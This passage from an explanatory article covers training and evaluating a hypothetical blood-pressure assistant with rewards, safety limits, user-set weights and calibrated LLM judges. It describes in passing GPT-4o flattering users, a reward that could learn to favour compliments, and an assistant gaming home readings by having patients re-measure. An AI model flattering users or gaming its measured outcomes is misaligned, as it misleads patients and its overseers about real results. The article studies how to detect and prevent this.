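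Rewarding hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely react warmly to a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that hearts could no longer make up for low helpfulness.

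### Setting a limit

A developer who doesn't want to trade safety for anything else can maximise one signal while keeping another within bounds:

maximise: average reward − β × drift

subject to: average cost ≤ limit

The best-known example for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Labellers compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The developers fit a reward model to the first set of labels and a cost model to the second. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training then enforces the limit through a weight, λ, that changes as training proceeds:

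adjusted reward = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harmful answers, and falls while the average cost is below the limit, though never below zero.

Suppose a blood pressure assistant can respond to a high reading by suggesting a new dose or by sending the patient to a nurse. Suggesting a dose earns an average reward of 2, and clinicians judge 5% of those suggestions unsafe. Sending the patient to a nurse earns an average reward of 1, and clinicians judge 1% of those responses unsafe. If at most 2% of all responses may be judged unsafe, the assistant can suggest a dose up to a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. At that rate, its average reward is 1.25.

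A fixed weight can't reliably produce that mixture. Suggesting a dose adds 1 to the reward and four percentage points to the risk, so the two options are equally good when the penalty for an unsafe answer is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Ignoring drift, the best policy always suggests a dose if the penalty is smaller, giving unsafe advice 5% of the time, and never suggests one if it is larger. A developer who sets a limit only has to say how much risk is acceptable, which clinicians can judge, and the training algorithm searches for the weight.

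Safe RLHF uses preference labels for both signals, but the formula works equally well with a measured outcome. A developer could improve patients' blood pressure subject to a limit on advice that clinicians judge unsafe, or maximise patients' preferences provided that blood pressure gets no worse than under the current version. The first is usually more practical because a cost model can score every answer during training, whereas blood pressure takes weeks to respond and serious accidents are too rare to count for every version.

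A limit on average cost can still permit a terrible answer. Suppose the limit is zero, 99 answers have a cost of −0.1, and one has a cost of 9. The average is −0.009, so the policy meets the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the average as a relaxation that makes the problem feasible to solve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method for training models that meet it with high probability.

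*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises several alternatives that researchers have since developed. One, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method trades off reward against cost while the model writes an answer, without changing the model's weights.

None of these methods can limit a harm that the cost doesn't measure. If the labellers can't tell that an answer is dangerous, the cost model will learn to score it as safe, and training may favour it for its higher reward. Strict limits make most sense for things that people refuse to trade off against other goals. Developers can keep using weights for the other goals, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines weighted goals and strict limits in a single objective.

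### Letting people choose which outcomes count

With both weights and limits, a developer decides what matters for everyone. Silver and Sutton would leave more of that decision to each user, through a system with two levels. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might look like this:

lower level: find the policy that maximises w₁ × heart health + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

upper level: find the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that make the user most satisfied with that policy

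Suppose the user is a nurse on night shifts, and the assistant keeps sending her out for walks when she should be asleep. Her step count rises but her satisfaction falls, so the upper level moves weight from steps to sleep. The system needs few ratings from her because her watch supplies thousands of readings between ratings. Silver and Sutton suggest that this approach could let a small amount of human data support a large amount of autonomous learning.

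This approach assumes that the user's satisfaction is a better guide to what is good for her than any fixed formula. Suppose a demanding exercise plan lowers her resting heart rate by six beats a minute and she rates it 3.5 out of 5, while an easy plan lowers it by one beat and she rates it 4.5. The upper level will reduce the weight on heart health until the lower level produces the easy plan. She may prefer an easier life to a healthier heart, in which case this change is correct. But if she gave the demanding plan a low rating because she was tired that evening, the new weights are wrong, and the system will use the readings from her watch to optimize for the wrong goal.

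Silver and Sutton note that one can view the user's feedback as the system's overall objective and the measurements as only a means to it. On that view, nothing stops the system from neglecting her heart rate if doing so earns better ratings. User ratings may have helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and they could have the same effect here, though more slowly.

A flawed rating can do more damage when the upper level is free to change more. If the upper level can adjust only three weights, the worst result is a poor mixture of heart health, sleep and steps. It can't reward the assistant for complimenting the user, because none of the three measurements records compliments. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in all of the assistant's interactions with the user and her environment. Such a network could capture much more of what she wants, but it could also learn to reward compliments.

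Developers could reduce the risk by setting a minimum weight on heart health, or by asking for hindsight feedback after a few months instead of a rating the same evening. Silver and Sutton hope that people's complaints would correct a bad reward in time. This is plausible for sore legs and lost sleep, which the user feels, but less so for a slow rise in blood pressure, which she doesn't. Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal and report no experiments with it.

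### Correcting judgements with a few outcomes

Outcomes can also be useful when there are too few of them to train on. Suppose 100,000 patients have used the blood pressure assistant for six months. An AI judge reads each patient's conversations and estimates the probability that her blood pressure is now under control. The hospital can afford to measure only 1,000 patients, chosen at random. Relying only on the judge's estimates would carry over the judge's bias, but ignoring them and using only the 1,000 measurements would discard the useful information they contain.

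Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to use both:

estimate = average score over all patients − average error on the measured patients

The error is the judge's score minus the outcome, which is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is under control and 0 if not. Suppose the judge's scores average 0.62 over all 100,000 patients. Among the 1,000 measured patients they average 0.61, but only 52% of those patients have their blood pressure under control. The scores are therefore 0.09 too high on average, so the estimated share of all patients with blood pressure under control is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53.

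This is close to the 52% that the hospital measured directly, but it is more precise. Its standard error is

√(variance of the error / number of outcomes + variance of the scores / number of scores)

Suppose the variances are 0.25 for the outcomes, 0.15 for the scores and 0.10 for the errors. The standard errors are then

outcomes alone: √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0158

outcomes and scores: √(0.10 / 1,000 + 0.15 / 100,000) = 0.0101

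The 95% interval shrinks from about 3.1 percentage points on either side to 2.0. Without the judge, the hospital would have to measure about 2,460 patients to get the same precision. Collecting more scores would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.0100. The hospital would gain more from improving the judge or measuring more patients.

The judge can be inaccurate, but the measured patients must resemble the rest. If the hospital measured only patients who kept their appointments, it would base its correction on the judge's errors with conscientious patients and apply it to everyone. The hospital also shouldn't train the judge on the 1,000 patients, because the judge's errors on them would then be unusually small.

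A bad enough judge makes the estimate worse. If its scores had the same variance but no relation to the outcomes, the variance of the errors would be 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the standard error would rise to 0.0200. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight:

estimate = average outcome + weight × (average score over all patients − average score of the measured patients)

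A weight of 1 gives the original method, so the result in the example is still 0.52 + (0.62 − 0.61) = 0.53, and with a weight of 0, the judge has no effect. The hospital can calculate the best weight from its own data, so with enough measurements a useless judge does essentially no harm.

### Calibrating AI judges

Companies that use language models as judges often report the uncorrected average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a judge's mistakes can bias this average, and offers a corrected estimate with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to judges that answer yes or no, and proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased no matter how few cases have known answers.

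A correction to a judge's scores that works for one version of an assistant may be wrong for the next. If the new version writes longer answers and the judge likes length, its scores will rise even if patients do no better. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labelled sample to learn how the judge's scores translate into true ones, taking answer length into account. For each new version, they label another small sample and check whether the average error of the corrected scores is still zero.

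They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Arena and five versions of a chatbot. The translation learned from the first version worked for three of the others but failed for one that the researchers had made deliberately unhelpful, whose true scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals calculated from the uncorrected scores never contained the true value, whereas about 95% of the corrected intervals did. With labels for only 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost.

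The "true" scores in this experiment came from another language model, GPT-5. The results therefore show that the statistics work, but not that a judge can predict what happens to users. The test can also miss errors that average out to zero, such as when a judge overestimates outcomes for older patients and underestimates them for younger ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared an LLM judge's scores with real purchases. They studied a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents on seven qualities. Parents bought a subscription after 25 of the conversations.

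| Quality | Correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Judging when to move forward and when to wait | 0.35 |
| Remembering what the parent said earlier | 0.02 |
| Weighted total of all seven qualities | 0.27 |

A company that trusted the total score would have rewarded good memory, which had no detectable connection with sales. When Chen and colleagues gave memory no weight and doubled the weight on timing, the total score's correlation with sales rose to 0.35. The sample is small, and they chose and tested the new weights partly on the same conversations, so the improvement needs confirming on new ones. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In their earlier pilot with 14 conversations, higher scores seemed to go with fewer sales, largely because the pilot included AI agents, which scored well and sold nothing.

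A purchase is an outcome for the seller as well as the customer, so a judge calibrated to purchases will favour conversations that persuade parents to pay, whether or not their children find partners. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these customers include elderly people making financial decisions under emotional pressure. Their evaluation system therefore blocks a release after a serious safety failure, regardless of sales, and uses purchases to check whether the quality scores are valid.

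### A plan for one assistant

For the blood pressure assistant and its 100,000 patients, a developer and a hospital might divide the signals as follows.

| Signal | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels from patients and nurses | Training | They are plentiful and cover clarity and respect |
| Patients' home readings after eight weeks | Training | They show whether the advice worked |
| Patients' views on side effects after eight weeks | Setting the training weights | Only patients can say how much dizziness they would accept |
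| Clinicians' ratings of unsafe advice | Limit | Nobody wants to trade dangerous advice for better readings |
| Clinic readings from 1,000 patients chosen at random | Audit | Staff take them, so the assistant has little influence over them |
| Strokes and hospital stays | Audit | They matter most but are slow and rare |

To learn from home blood pressure readings without confounding, the assistant would sometimes choose at random between two recommendations that clinicians consider equally acceptable. The developer would fit a reward model to the readings that followed and add its score to the score from the preference labels. Patients' views on side effects would adjust the weights, but only within a range set by clinicians, so that a few evenings of side effects couldn't reduce the weight on blood pressure to zero.

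The limit would have two parts, because an average can hide a rare but serious error. Clinicians would have to judge no more than 1% of sampled answers unsafe, and any advice to ignore chest pain would block the release. If the assistant handled 300 test conversations about chest pain without giving such advice, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. That is weak assurance against an error that could be fatal, so the hospital might also send every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse.

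The hospital would release each new version to a random group of patients first and measure 200 of them in the clinic. With the variances used earlier, this would give the hospital an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven percentage points in the AI judge's average error. If it detected a shift, the hospital would stop relying on the judge for that version until it had measured more patients.

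Clinic readings can also reveal whether the assistant has learned to improve home readings without improving patients' health. For example, it might tell patients to measure again until the number looks better. Home readings would then improve while clinic readings stayed the same. This comparison works because the assistant isn't rewarded for good clinic readings. If the developer trained on those too, the assistant might learn to tell patients to take their pills more carefully just before an appointment, and both sets of readings would improve.

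A measure that has predicted outcomes well can still be unsafe to train on, as Meta's work on hearts illustrates. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and Han and colleagues recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to block bad releases. But Meta hadn't trained those ten models to get hearts. Training on the score favours any answer that the score overrates, so the correlation could be much weaker for models trained that way.

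An audit can also become less reliable when it is used to choose between versions. Suppose the developer makes 20 equally good versions and the hospital estimates each one's success rate with a standard error of one percentage point. By chance alone, the version with the highest estimate will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. The hospital should measure the chosen version's success rate on new patients before reporting it. It could also tell the developer only whether each version passed, although a developer who fails often enough will still learn something about the test.

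Reserving these measures leaves the developer with less training data. But 1,000 clinic readings would add little to home readings from 100,000 patients, and strokes are too rare for the assistant to learn much from them.
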